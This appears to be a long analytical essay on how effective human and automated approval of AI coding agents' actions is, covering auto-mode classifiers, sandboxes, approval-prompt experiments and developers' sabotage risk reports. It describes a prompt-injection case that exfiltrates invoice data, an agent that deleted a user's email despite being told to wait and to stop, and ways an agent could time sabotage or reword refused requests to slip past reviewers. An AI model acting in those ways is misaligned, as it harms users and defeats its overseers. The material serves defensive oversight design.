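The miss rates in the last row don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because auto mode also missed far fewer synthetic cases than real ones. Auto mode's synthetic cases, however, were attempts to leak data. OpenAI found that its reviewer approves 99.1 percent of real requests. Trębacz and colleagues use that figure only to measure convenience, and it doesn't show that the reviewer is safe.

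OpenAI's reviewer gets more context than Anthropic's. It can also make its own read-only checks, so it could in principle open a script before approving it, although OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, says the reviewer rarely makes them. But the reviewer also reads what the agent tells the user, which gives the agent a chance to influence it.

Neither product lets the user overrule every refusal. A Codex user can approve one refused action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Claude Code's classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. To do this, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

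Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks its actions.

### The approver who actually exists

The best argument for automated approval is that it seldom replaces a careful human reviewer. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. By August it was comparing the classifier with a typical user, which is a low standard given the testers' catch rate of 14 percent.

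The argument doesn't depend on those testers. Suppose people caught 60 percent of unwanted actions whenever a prompt appeared, as Yan's participants did when they decided about every action. About a quarter of Claude Code sessions began with prompts off, so if unwanted actions were spread evenly across sessions, people would catch at most 45 percent of them. A classifier that caught 83 percent would do much better. But on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, auto mode caught only 19 percent, and an attentive user might well do better. The classifier seems likely to be better than the user at stopping obviously destructive commands, but worse at recognizing plausible actions that nobody asked for.

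Simon Willison objects less to removing the human approver than to replacing them with an AI. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) said he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against planted instructions because a model's answers can vary. He preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He also noted that auto mode's default rules let the agent install software packages a project already lists, so a compromised package could get through. By August he accepted that auto mode was better than constant human approval. Later that month, he again recommended sandboxes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026), after an outside researcher reported getting past auto mode in most attempts and seeing it block some of the agent's efforts to clean up.

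Anthropic says that a sandbox takes work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability, and that network access weakens the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't check whether the user wanted an action it permits. A classifier is meant to prevent bad decisions, while a sandbox limits the damage from them, so neither replaces the other.

Another objection is that the agent and the classifier may make the same mistakes, since both are Claude models in auto mode. If the agent reads "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, a similar model may read it the same way, even if it can't see the agent's explanation. The March results are consistent with this, as the classifier missed 17 percent of the actions that Claude had really attempted but only 5.7 percent of the synthetic ones. However, the two sets contained different kinds of action, so shared errors may not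 be the reason. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer helps because, unlike the main agent, it isn't under pressure to finish the task. This should reduce errors caused by eagerness to finish, but not those caused by a shared misunderstanding. Anthropic could test for shared errors by running classifiers from several companies on the same real cases of overreach.

Human and automated approvers also share the weakness of reviewing one action at a time. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. In OpenAI's view, a safety system must check both whether each action is allowed and what the sequence is working toward.

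Users may also understand less of what their agents do. Someone who approves each command might notice that the agent has misunderstood the task or is working in the wrong folder. Users who seldom read commands before approving them lose less of this understanding. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, the engineer Kai Zhou usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once and checks on them when necessary. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning (Vorwerck). He can review the finished code, but it won't show everything the agent did to produce it.

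Responsibility also becomes less clear. If a developer approves a deletion at a prompt, the record shows who allowed it. In auto mode, the developer wrote the request, an administrator may have set the default, and Anthropic wrote most of the rules by which its model approved the command. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That attitude is sound for a user who chose auto mode and knows its limits, but it is harder to expect of someone who never changed the default. Still, if a developer approves a command without thinking, the approval gives the company someone to blame but doesn't protect it.

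### What is left for the person

More people now start in auto mode without choosing it. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organizations switched. By November 12, Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions started by scripts or configured for US health-privacy rules still began in Manual mode.

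Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Some of Anthropic's customers already do. Kunsman checks each tool call by hand when a session touches these systems. Zhou goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

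This advice is hard to follow when the danger is unexpected. A user has to know in advance that a session will affect a live system, but Anthropic designed auto mode partly to catch agents that mistake a shared resource for one used only for testing. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes attempted changes to a production database. An "ask" rule for particular tools or commands is more dependable than remembering to switch modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists such rules among the cases that Claude Code never approves automatically in any mode.

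The human task has therefore partly moved to rarer and harder cases. In OpenAI's sample, the user answered three questions in 10,000 actions. Each arose because one AI agent proposed an action, another rejected it, and neither could resolve the conflict. These questions should get more attention than the 720 they replaced, because they are fewer and each is more likely to matter. But the user may have been doing something else for hours and must first work out what the agent was trying to achieve. The user will also be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned.

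Dangerous requests that the reviewer approves are even harder for the user to find, because no prompt draws attention to them. If all seven refusals in the sample were correct, and the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of dangerous requests as it did in the synthetic test, it approved about 0.75 dangerous requests per 10,000 actions. An auditor reading approved requests at random would find about one dangerous request in every 950. This estimate excludes any damage done inside the sandbox.

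## Ways to keep human approval effective

Even with a sandbox and a classifier, some requests reach a human reviewer. A company can make the reviewer's answers more useful by sending fewer requests, making each one easier to judge, or helping the reviewer stay attentive. Sending fewer requests is the easiest of these for reviewers, since they don't have to do anything differently at the prompt.

### Fewer requests

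In a post on containing its agents, Anthropic distinguishes supervising what an agent does from supervising what it can do. A sandbox limits what the agent can do. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to each command and every program the command starts, so they also cover the script that `npm test` runs, which the developer can't see. The limits have to cover both files and the network, because an agent with free network access could upload any private key it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere could change the settings that confine it. The default sandbox in the code editor Zed blocks network requests, writing outside the project, and writing to the folder that stores the project's history.

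Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent in internal tests. The company behind Cursor, another coding tool, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often (The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026)). Both figures come from the companies that sell the tools, and neither measures harm.

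Removing harmless prompts may also help reviewers judge the remaining ones correctly. Suppose one of a developer's 1,000 prompts is dangerous and a sandbox removes 840 harmless ones. The share of prompts that are dangerous rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.6 percent, and the hypothetical reviewer with a d′ of 3 would catch about 42 percent of dangerous actions instead of 21 percent. This assumes the dangerous action still triggers a prompt because it needs access outside the sandbox. An action that deletes unsaved work inside the project would now run without a prompt.

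Sandboxes also block legitimate work. In the Cursor forum thread *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying*, a reply acknowledges that the agent doesn't always retry a blocked command with full permissions after the user accepts it, especially `git push`, which uploads code to a shared server. Such problems give people a reason to switch the sandbox off. Sandboxes aren't always secure either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures, some of which occurred through network routes it had deliberately left open.

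Giving an agent narrow credentials removes some dangers altogether. Coding agents usually run with the same permissions as their user, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. If the developer can delete the customer database, so can the agent. If the agent has a separate login that can only read the database, it can't delete it, even if the developer approves the deletion. But somebody has to create and maintain these logins, and the agent will fail at some tasks the developer wanted done.

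Refusing an action prevents less harm when the action can be undone. In the earlier calculation, reading a prompt for a deletion saved 288 seconds on average if one deletion in 100 was dangerous and each mistake took ten hours to repair. If the software keeps a copy that takes five minutes to restore, reading the prompt saves only 2.4 seconds on average but takes 20, so the agent can delete without asking. This works only if someone notices the mistake while the copy still exists, and it doesn't help with mistakes that can't be undone, such as leaking a password.

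Fixed rules can settle many of the remaining cases. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend checking rules that deny an action first, then rules that allow one, so that a broad permission can't override a prohibition. Only what is left goes to a person. They sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do, but they don't test how much harm the rules prevent. The rules also need to leave few cases for a person, because Yan's participants chose "ask" for most of their rules and then approved most of the overreach.

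### An instruction to ask first is not a gate

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an agent called OpenClaw look through her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting anyway. The chat log that Willison reproduces shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down there.

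Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue lost her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* mentions hundreds of emails. One command in the log was meant to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on the agent's list of mail to keep.

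The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was too large for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, so the software compacted the conversation into a shorter version that left out her instruction. She wasn't sure this was the whole cause. She had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but thought she might have missed one.

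Yue's instruction was text that the model had to retain and follow. An enforced gate is a separate program between the model and the email account that holds each deletion until the user approves it. It works even if the model loses the instruction. A login that could read and label mail but not delete it would also have worked. Her messages telling the agent to stop had the same weakness as the instruction, since they too were text that the model had to follow. A reliable stop button shuts down the agent from outside, and the user has to be able to reach it from a phone.

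Afterward, OpenClaw saved a rule in its memory requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. This rule is another instruction that the agent could lose or fail to follow.

Yue never got a prompt to approve, so approval fatigue in the narrow sense didn't cause the deletions, but learned trust contributed. She called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. Asking her about each email separately would have created a new problem by producing hundreds of nearly identical prompts. A single request showing the number of emails, the selection rule and a few examples would have been easier to judge.

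### Approving a plan

When an agent presents a plan, the user can make one decision instead of dozens and can object to the approach before work starts. Users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, which suggests they use this opportunity.

Approving a plan has a weakness, because the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite the interviews by Dhanorkar's team, in which developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. Small errors in carrying out the plan can also add up. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95 percent accuracy per step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If errors are independent, such a system completes all 20 without a mistake only 36 percent of the time.

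A person who approves an agent's plan also needs to check the work later. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all its changes together. Batch review suits reversible work such as editing code. The agent should still stop for approval before any irreversible step, even if the plan mentioned it.

### Showing what an action would complete

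A permission prompt can also be misleading because of what happened before it. In an example from a November 2026 study by Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from a supplier contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would complete a sequence of steps that breaks the user's instruction.

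A reviewer who sees only an agent's last step can't tell when it combines with earlier steps to break a user's restriction. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval prompt that repeats the restriction word for word and gives the exact tool, file and recipient. It also describes the combined effect of the steps, for example that an attachment built from raw invoice rows would go to an auditor. These facts come from a program that records what the agent did, not from the agent's own account, and the reviewer can open the recorded events behind the described effect. The prompt doesn't call the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide whether it is one.

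The table adds comprehension and decision times to the approval rates from their experiment with 80 volunteers.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 57% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 68% | 23 s |
| Details, instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 77% | 39 s |
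| Same facts, organized by consequence | 24% | 86% | 82% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the consequence prompt gave people the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of how the facts were organized. After statistical adjustment, people with the consequence prompt approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People with the consequence prompt also decided about five seconds faster. Both groups found the task much more demanding than people with the short description did.

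The consequence prompt didn't help with violations that depended on links across several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with it and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a file that passed through several others, and that a diagram might do better. With only 30 cases in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The participants were unpaid, and the analysis wasn't preregistered.

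The statements about consequences were always correct in the experiment, but in practice a monitor has to work out the consequences itself. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor recognized 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence for the other six. A reviewer may be less careful with a confidently worded summary that omits the problem than with no summary. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose testing people with deliberately wrong summaries.

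The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Used this way, it reduced unauthorized effects from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one AI model, and from 58 to 7 with another. The agents completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks in each case. When the monitor's records were incomplete, completion of harmless tasks fell to 77 percent, because the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't assess. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

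Better approval prompts take about twice as long to answer, so they are more practical when there are fewer. Fifty short prompts a day at 16 seconds each take a developer about 13 minutes. If a sandbox cuts the number to eight, the developer can spend 33 seconds on each and finish in under five minutes.

### Planted test cases

Airport security screeners face the same problem of rare targets. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners shortly afterward whether they caught them. This makes targets less rare and gives the employer a record of how often each screener catches them.

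A coding agent could do something similar by occasionally displaying a dangerous command in place of the real one, as in Anthropic's experiment. Approving the command would run nothing, and the developer would see the result immediately. Suppose one real prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the software adds one test for every 100 prompts. If the reviewer with a d′ of 3 adjusts to the new frequency, their catch rate rises from about 21 to 50 percent. For every 10,000 real prompts, the reviewer also refuses about 13 harmless requests instead of 1 and answers 100 extra prompts.

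These figures assume that reviewers can't tell tests from real requests and that they care equally about both. The best evidence for the approach is Wolfe's experiments, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. If the tests all use the same few commands, developers may learn to recognize them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers who fail a test should get a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results in performance reviews, and reviewers might then refuse anything unusual to protect their scores.

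### Changing warnings and forced questions

Changing how warnings look can slow habituation, as it did in a field experiment by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues. A new color or layout would help a developer notice a coding agent's approval prompt, but it wouldn't reveal what a hidden script does. A mandatory pause wouldn't reveal that either, and making people wait before answering was one of the remedies that mostly failed in visual search.

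Having to answer a question before approving demands more of a reviewer than having to wait. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think about it before deciding. However, the most effective designs were often the ones people found most frustrating (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

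Ghosh and colleagues tested such questions on AI plans. Each of the 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a planted flaw, such as a missing or irrelevant step. One group had to name an assumption behind a step, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, and a third did both. The control group only clicked "Proceed".

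People who named an assumption accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed reliably from the control group. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the assumption question to less accurate feedback, contrary to the raw results. That analysis also reversed the raw difference between flawed and correct plans, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that either question is better than none.

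Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination didn't produce the best results. Participants' ratings are therefore a poor way to choose between such designs. The experiment involved only five tasks, and a developer who had to answer the same question 50 times a day might soon do so without thinking.

### Breaks, rotation and second reviewers

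Breaks help most when detection falls because of time on the task. A limit of 50 reviews per shift would at best have kept Anthropic's testers at their early catch rate of 17 percent. A limit could help much more with reviewers who start at a higher catch rate and decline quickly.

Rotating tasks or reviewers may also counter complacency. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy gave participants temporary manual control of a task they had been monitoring. Afterward, participants noticed more of the automation's failures. A developer could do some of the agent's work by hand. Moving reviews between people is harder, because each new reviewer has to learn what the agent was supposed to do, and a developer who works alone has nobody to hand them to.

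A second reviewer helps only with what the first one misses. If each reviewer catches 60 percent of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84 percent. But a command that looks harmless to one person will often look harmless to another. If the second reviewer catches only 30 percent of what the first lets through, they catch 72 percent together, for twice the work. Each may also check less carefully, expecting the other to find the problem. Second review is therefore best kept for a few irreversible actions, with neither reviewer seeing the other's answer first.

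### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skills it needs

In Bainbridge's irony, people lose skills they no longer practice. Mitchell and colleagues sum up their version as "oversight degrades the overseer". They want agent developers and the organizations that deploy agents to treat human reviewers' needs as seriously as the agents' abilities.

One proposal is for developers to build agents that sometimes ask users to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, the agent could ask users what assumption their approval depends on. It should also group related actions and automatically check whatever doesn't need human judgment.

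Employers should schedule breaks, have staff regularly work without AI, and train them to notice when their attention is fading. They could track whether reviews get shorter as the agent's work becomes more complex. The people who approve actions shouldn't benefit from approving them, and employers should drop output targets that discourage careful review.

Many of these measures, such as breaks, rotation and planted tests, don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired, which is an advantage over telling people to be careful. But Mitchell and colleagues assembled their list from research in several fields and didn't test the measures together. Some also conflict with how people use agents. For example, a reviewer with no stake in the result would often know less about what the user wanted.

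The evidence for the loss of skill is mixed. It includes an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI, a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and developers' own descriptions of losing touch with their code. The colonoscopy study is the most relevant because it concerns how well professionals spot something abnormal, but it was observational, so changes in patients or working conditions could also explain its result. Brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether someone can find a faulty command.

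None of these studies measures whether people catch fewer of an agent's errors after months of overseeing it. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues got better at finding defects once they saw the results of their earlier work. The experiment was short, but it suggests that overseeing an agent can also teach people what to look for.

Reviewers who miss defects may have lost the skill to find them, or they may just not be using it. An employer could check by planting a defect in an agent's work and telling the reviewers who approved it that something is wrong. Those who then find the defect still have the skill, and better attention or incentives might be enough. Those who can't find it may need practice, although some may never have had the skill. Testing the same people before and after a year of working with agents would show whether their skill had declined.

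Training agents on users' approvals could also make errors harder to notice, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Tired users may approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, and training would then make such plans more common. This is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and don't document a case. A company can reduce the risk by not treating a quick approval as evidence that the action was right.

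### A policy for one coding agent

Suppose a developer uses an agent to maintain the code of an online shop. The agent works in a sandbox where it can change only the project folder, and it can reach the network only through approved tools. It has its own login for a shared test database but none for the live one. The illustrative policy below applies Huang and Zhou's order of deny, allow and ask to ten ordinary actions.

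| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file | Run | Version control keeps the old version |
| Run the project's tests | Run | A prompt would hide the script, and the sandbox limits the damage |
| Delete generated build files | Run | One command recreates them |
| Upload a new branch to the team's server | Run | It leaves colleagues' code unchanged, and software first scans it for passwords |
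| Add an outside package | Ask | The prompt shows its publisher, its age and why the agent needs it |
| Change the structure of the test database | Ask | Colleagues use it, and the prompt lists any data that would disappear |
| Send a message to a colleague | Ask | The prompt shows the recipient and the full text |
| Read login keys outside the project | Block | The task doesn't require them |
| Overwrite the team's main branch | Block | A mistake could destroy colleagues' work |
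| Delete records from the live customer database | Block | A person must do this directly |

Software outside the model enforces every row. The sandbox blocks access to the keys, the team's server refuses to overwrite the main branch, and the agent has no login for the live database. The "ask" rows use an approval gate like the one Yue's agent lacked. If six of the agent's 200 daily actions require approval, the developer spends about three minutes a day on prompts, even at 33 seconds each.

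With 30 approvals a week, the company could give each developer one planted test a week. This would measure an individual's catch rate only slowly. If a developer caught 12 of 20 tests over 20 weeks, their true catch rate could be from about 39 to 78 percent. Ten developers would take 200 tests in the same period, and if they caught 120, the group's overall catch rate could be from about 53 to 67 percent.

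The policy still has a gap of the kind Hossain and colleagues describe. The agent could copy customer records from the test database into a file and upload it with a new branch. The policy would permit every step, and a scan for passwords wouldn't find the records. Filling the test database with invented records would close this gap without adding an approval prompt.

The agent could also make edits that nobody asked for, since edits run automatically. The developer and a colleague can look for these when they review the finished branch, before merging it into the main code. They can see all the changes together, and rejecting the branch still prevents the edits from reaching customers.

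## What human oversight can support in a safety argument

The company behind the online shop might tell its customers that its agent is safe because a human approves every consequential action. That claim would be part of a safety argument, which is a structured, evidence-backed case that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company could make the claim in good faith and still be wrong, because an approval step prevents harm only if several other things are true.

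### What the approval claim needs

Six things have to be true of a dangerous action before human approval can stop it.

| Requirement | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The action reaches a person | A record of executed actions, kept outside the agent, in which each consequential one matches a human decision |
| The prompt shows what matters | Pairs of harmful and harmless actions that look different at the prompt |
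| The person has time to judge | The number of requests per person, compared with how long a careful decision takes |
| The person would notice a problem | Catch and false-alarm rates for actions planted in ordinary work |
| The person has authority to refuse | Past refusals, and what happened afterward to the people who refused |
| Refusing stops the harm | Drills in which someone refuses or presses stop, and engineers check what still ran |

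A single failure in oversight is enough to let a harmful action through. The approval prompt for `npm test` doesn't show the script that the command runs, so a reviewer can't judge it even with plenty of time and authority. Summer Yue noticed at once that her agent was deleting email and objected, but she couldn't stop it from her phone.

A logged approval shows that someone clicked "Yes" on one request, but not what they understood, whether they had time to think, or whether refusing would have stopped the action. Even a complete approval log can't show that every consequential action reached a person, because it has no entries for actions that ran without a prompt. The company has to compare the log with a separate record of what the agent did. If the agent took 5,040 consequential actions in a month and the log contains 5,000 approvals, at least 40 actions bypassed the reviewers. Someone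 also has to decide which actions count as consequential, which is not just a matter of what they change on the computer. Reading a private message changes nothing there, but the user may care about it more than about a deleted file.

Records can also go unexamined. In a letter to Anthropic about the cybersecurity incidents, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest one then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. The evidence was in Anthropic's own files, but the company started reviewing its transcripts only when prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure two days earlier.

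Small weaknesses add up across the six requirements. Suppose 98 percent of dangerous actions reach a reviewer, and the prompt reveals the danger in 90 percent of those. Of the ones that remain at each step, the reviewer has enough time for 80 percent, notices the problem in 70 percent, is willing to refuse 95 percent, and prevents the harm by refusing in 99 percent. Human approval then stops

0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 46 percent

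of the dangerous actions, although no single figure is below 70 percent.

A company can measure four of the six together by planting dangerous actions in reviewers' ordinary work, because the result reflects the prompt, the time available, the reviewer's attention and their willingness to refuse. In the example, reviewers would catch 48 percent of the planted actions. The company would still need two more tests, one for actions that bypass the prompt and one for refusals that don't take effect.

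### When two checks miss the same thing

Few companies would rely on human approval alone. They add a classifier, a second reviewer or a later audit, and then argue that a dangerous action is unlikely to get past all of them. With two checks, the share of dangerous actions that gets past both is

m × q,

where m is the first check's miss rate and q is the second check's miss rate on the actions that the first one missed.

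Suppose each of two checks misses 10 percent of dangerous actions, and q is the share of the first check's misses that the second also misses. If their failures are independent, q is 10 percent and 1 percent of dangerous actions get through. If they fail on the same actions, q is 100 percent and 10 percent get through, the same as with one check. Testing each check separately would give a 10 percent miss rate for both in either case, so the only way to tell these cases apart is to send the same actions through both checks.

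In Anthropic's experiment, the 1,053 testers did even worse on the commands that the classifier had missed than on the full set.

Software engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several people write the same program separately. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million test cases and found that several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Two reviewers who never speak to each other may likewise overlook the same misleading command.

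Safety checks can fail together when they rely on the same information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four incidents to tests that one outside partner had built. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released models, as is standard in such tests, and the instructions wrongly told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. The same false belief later misled the monitors that Anthropic tried on the worst incident. A human reviewer who relies on an agent's summary of its own work can be misled in a similar way, and so can a second reviewer who reads the same summary.

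Heavy load can also make reviewers who work separately fail together. Suppose two reviewers never confer, and each misses 5 percent of dangerous actions on nine days out of ten. On the tenth day, just before a software release, each misses 55 percent. Each reviewer's average miss rate is 10 percent, so if their misses were independent, 1 percent of dangerous actions would get past both. Instead 3.25 percent do, nearly all of them on the busy day. Automated searches don't remove this pressure. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent for its first, incomplete search of the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

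People who trust an earlier check may look less carefully themselves. Suppose a classifier misses 10 percent of dangerous actions, and a human reviewer working alone also misses 10 percent. If the reviewer sees that the classifier has approved each action, and now misses 40 percent of the dangerous ones it let through, 4 percent of all dangerous actions get past both.

Hiding the note wouldn't remove this dependence completely, because the earlier check also makes dangerous actions rarer. At a base rate of 1 percent, 100 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the hypothetical reviewer with a d′ of 3 misses 51 of them. If a classifier first removes 90 of the 100, the base rate falls to about 0.1 percent and the reviewer misses 79 percent of the remaining 10, or about 8. The classifier makes the system much safer, but a company that multiplied the two original miss rates would have expected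 only 5 to get through.

A company can reduce dependence between reviewers by giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as the changed files instead of the agent's summary, and by withholding the first verdict until the second reviewer has decided. It should also measure how the checks perform together. To support a claim that at most 1 percent of dangerous actions get past all the checks, it would need to plant about 300 such actions and have none get through, by the same calculation as for a clean audit.

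### Mistakes and chosen moments

An average catch rate predicts how many of an agent's mistakes will get through review when those mistakes don't depend on who is reviewing or how alert they are. For example, if an agent misunderstands "clean up old branches" as often in the morning as late at night, both alert and tired reviewers will be asked to review the resulting errors.

Reviewers' average catch rate may not apply to an agent that chooses when to take dangerous actions. Suppose reviewers catch 95 percent of dangerous actions in good conditions, which cover 80 percent of all prompts, and 20 percent in bad conditions, such as the end of a long session. Their average catch rate is 80 percent, so 20 percent of dangerous mistakes would get through if they were spread evenly across prompts. If an agent could recognize the bad conditions and took dangerous actions only then, 80 percent would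 get through. A safety argument meant to cover such an agent therefore needs the catch rate in the worst conditions the agent could recognize.

An agent can also get a dangerous request approved just by persisting, without any plan. If reviewers refuse the request 60 percent of the time and the agent rewords it after each refusal, it will get approval within three attempts 78 percent of the time, provided the decisions are independent. This is a good reason to limit retries, as Claude Code and Codex do.

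An audit done after the agent has acted is more likely to include a harmful action if the agent has taken many of them. If the audit covers a random 10 percent of actions, a single harmful action has a 10 percent chance of being in the sample. With 10 harmful actions, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 65 percent, and with 50 it is over 99 percent. Audits therefore support a claim about harm that builds up over many steps much better than a claim about one irreversible act. These figures hold only if the agent can't tell which actions staff will examine.

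Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable released model at the time, would have difficulty choosing the right moment for sabotage. To carry out complex sabotage, the model would have to avoid obvious errors, keep its plans out of its written reasoning, and judge correctly how closely the company was monitoring it in each situation. A few clear attempts could be enough for Anthropic to withdraw the model or monitor it much more closely.

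This argument is reasonable, but it relies largely on the model's limitations. A more capable model would weaken it even if the reviewers stayed just as good. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that its case that the model had not reached a key autonomy threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

### How risk reports use human oversight

Developers have started to publish safety arguments of this kind as risk reports. These reports cover catastrophes, so the people they describe are mostly employees and code reviewers, not customers answering permission prompts. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed the report externally and agreed that the risk was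 low.

Anthropic's February 2026 report lists the safeguards on its internal use of AI. Employees report surprising behavior. A monitor checks at least 10 percent of most users' Claude Code prompts after the fact. Sandboxes and automatic monitors block some risky actions, and security controls protect the models. A person must review code before it enters a shared codebase, and Claude reviews it too but can't block the change. Anthropic doesn't think any one of these safeguards provides very strong assurance, but says that together they make it reasonably confident of detecting a large number of suspicious actions.

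This argument relies on combining safeguards, so it also depends on how often they fail together. An engineer may read a change less closely after seeing that Claude found nothing wrong with it. A useful test would plant sabotaged code in ordinary changes and count how much gets past both reviews when engineers have their normal workload.

Anthropic did measure some of its human oversight. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that automated graders had scored, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on the scores. This was a good precaution, because otherwise they would have relied on the graders' scores to find the graders' mistakes. They didn't see many important misses.

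The company also tested whether human investigators could recognize models it had trained to misbehave. In one exercise, a person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. In another, a short manual review found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned models, though it also found less serious problems in the four ordinary models used for comparison. These results are encouraging, but the samples are very small. A method that detects only 37 percent of saboteurs would still find three out of three about 5 percent of the time. The three saboteurs also had no specific training to conceal their actions, and the investigators were looking for misbehavior, whereas an employee reviewing their twentieth code change of the day usually is not.

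In the report, Anthropic is more cautious about everyday oversight. It had put "only modest effort" into finding out how reliably staff report bad behavior, and it wasn't confident that every important kind of problem would reach it. It had evaluated its automatic monitors but not tested them end to end. It had no monitoring aimed at sabotage in customers' use of its models, and relied on users and outside researchers to report it voluntarily.

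These gaps matter because much of the safety argument depends on human oversight. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic called the harm it was most concerned about "highly plausible" if AI models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, though this also depended on the models' goals and on monitoring. A company that makes this argument needs to know how much its staff actually oversee. Otherwise, oversight could gradually decline as agents take on longer tasks, without the company updating its written argument.

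Outside reviews help, but what they can establish depends on what the reviewers see. METR (2026) received both public and nonpublic evidence for its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clearly presented but wanted further analysis. After Anthropic revised the report in March, METR reviewed the new version too, but recommended that readers use its review of the original, which shows how the argument stood before the outside reviewers' criticism.

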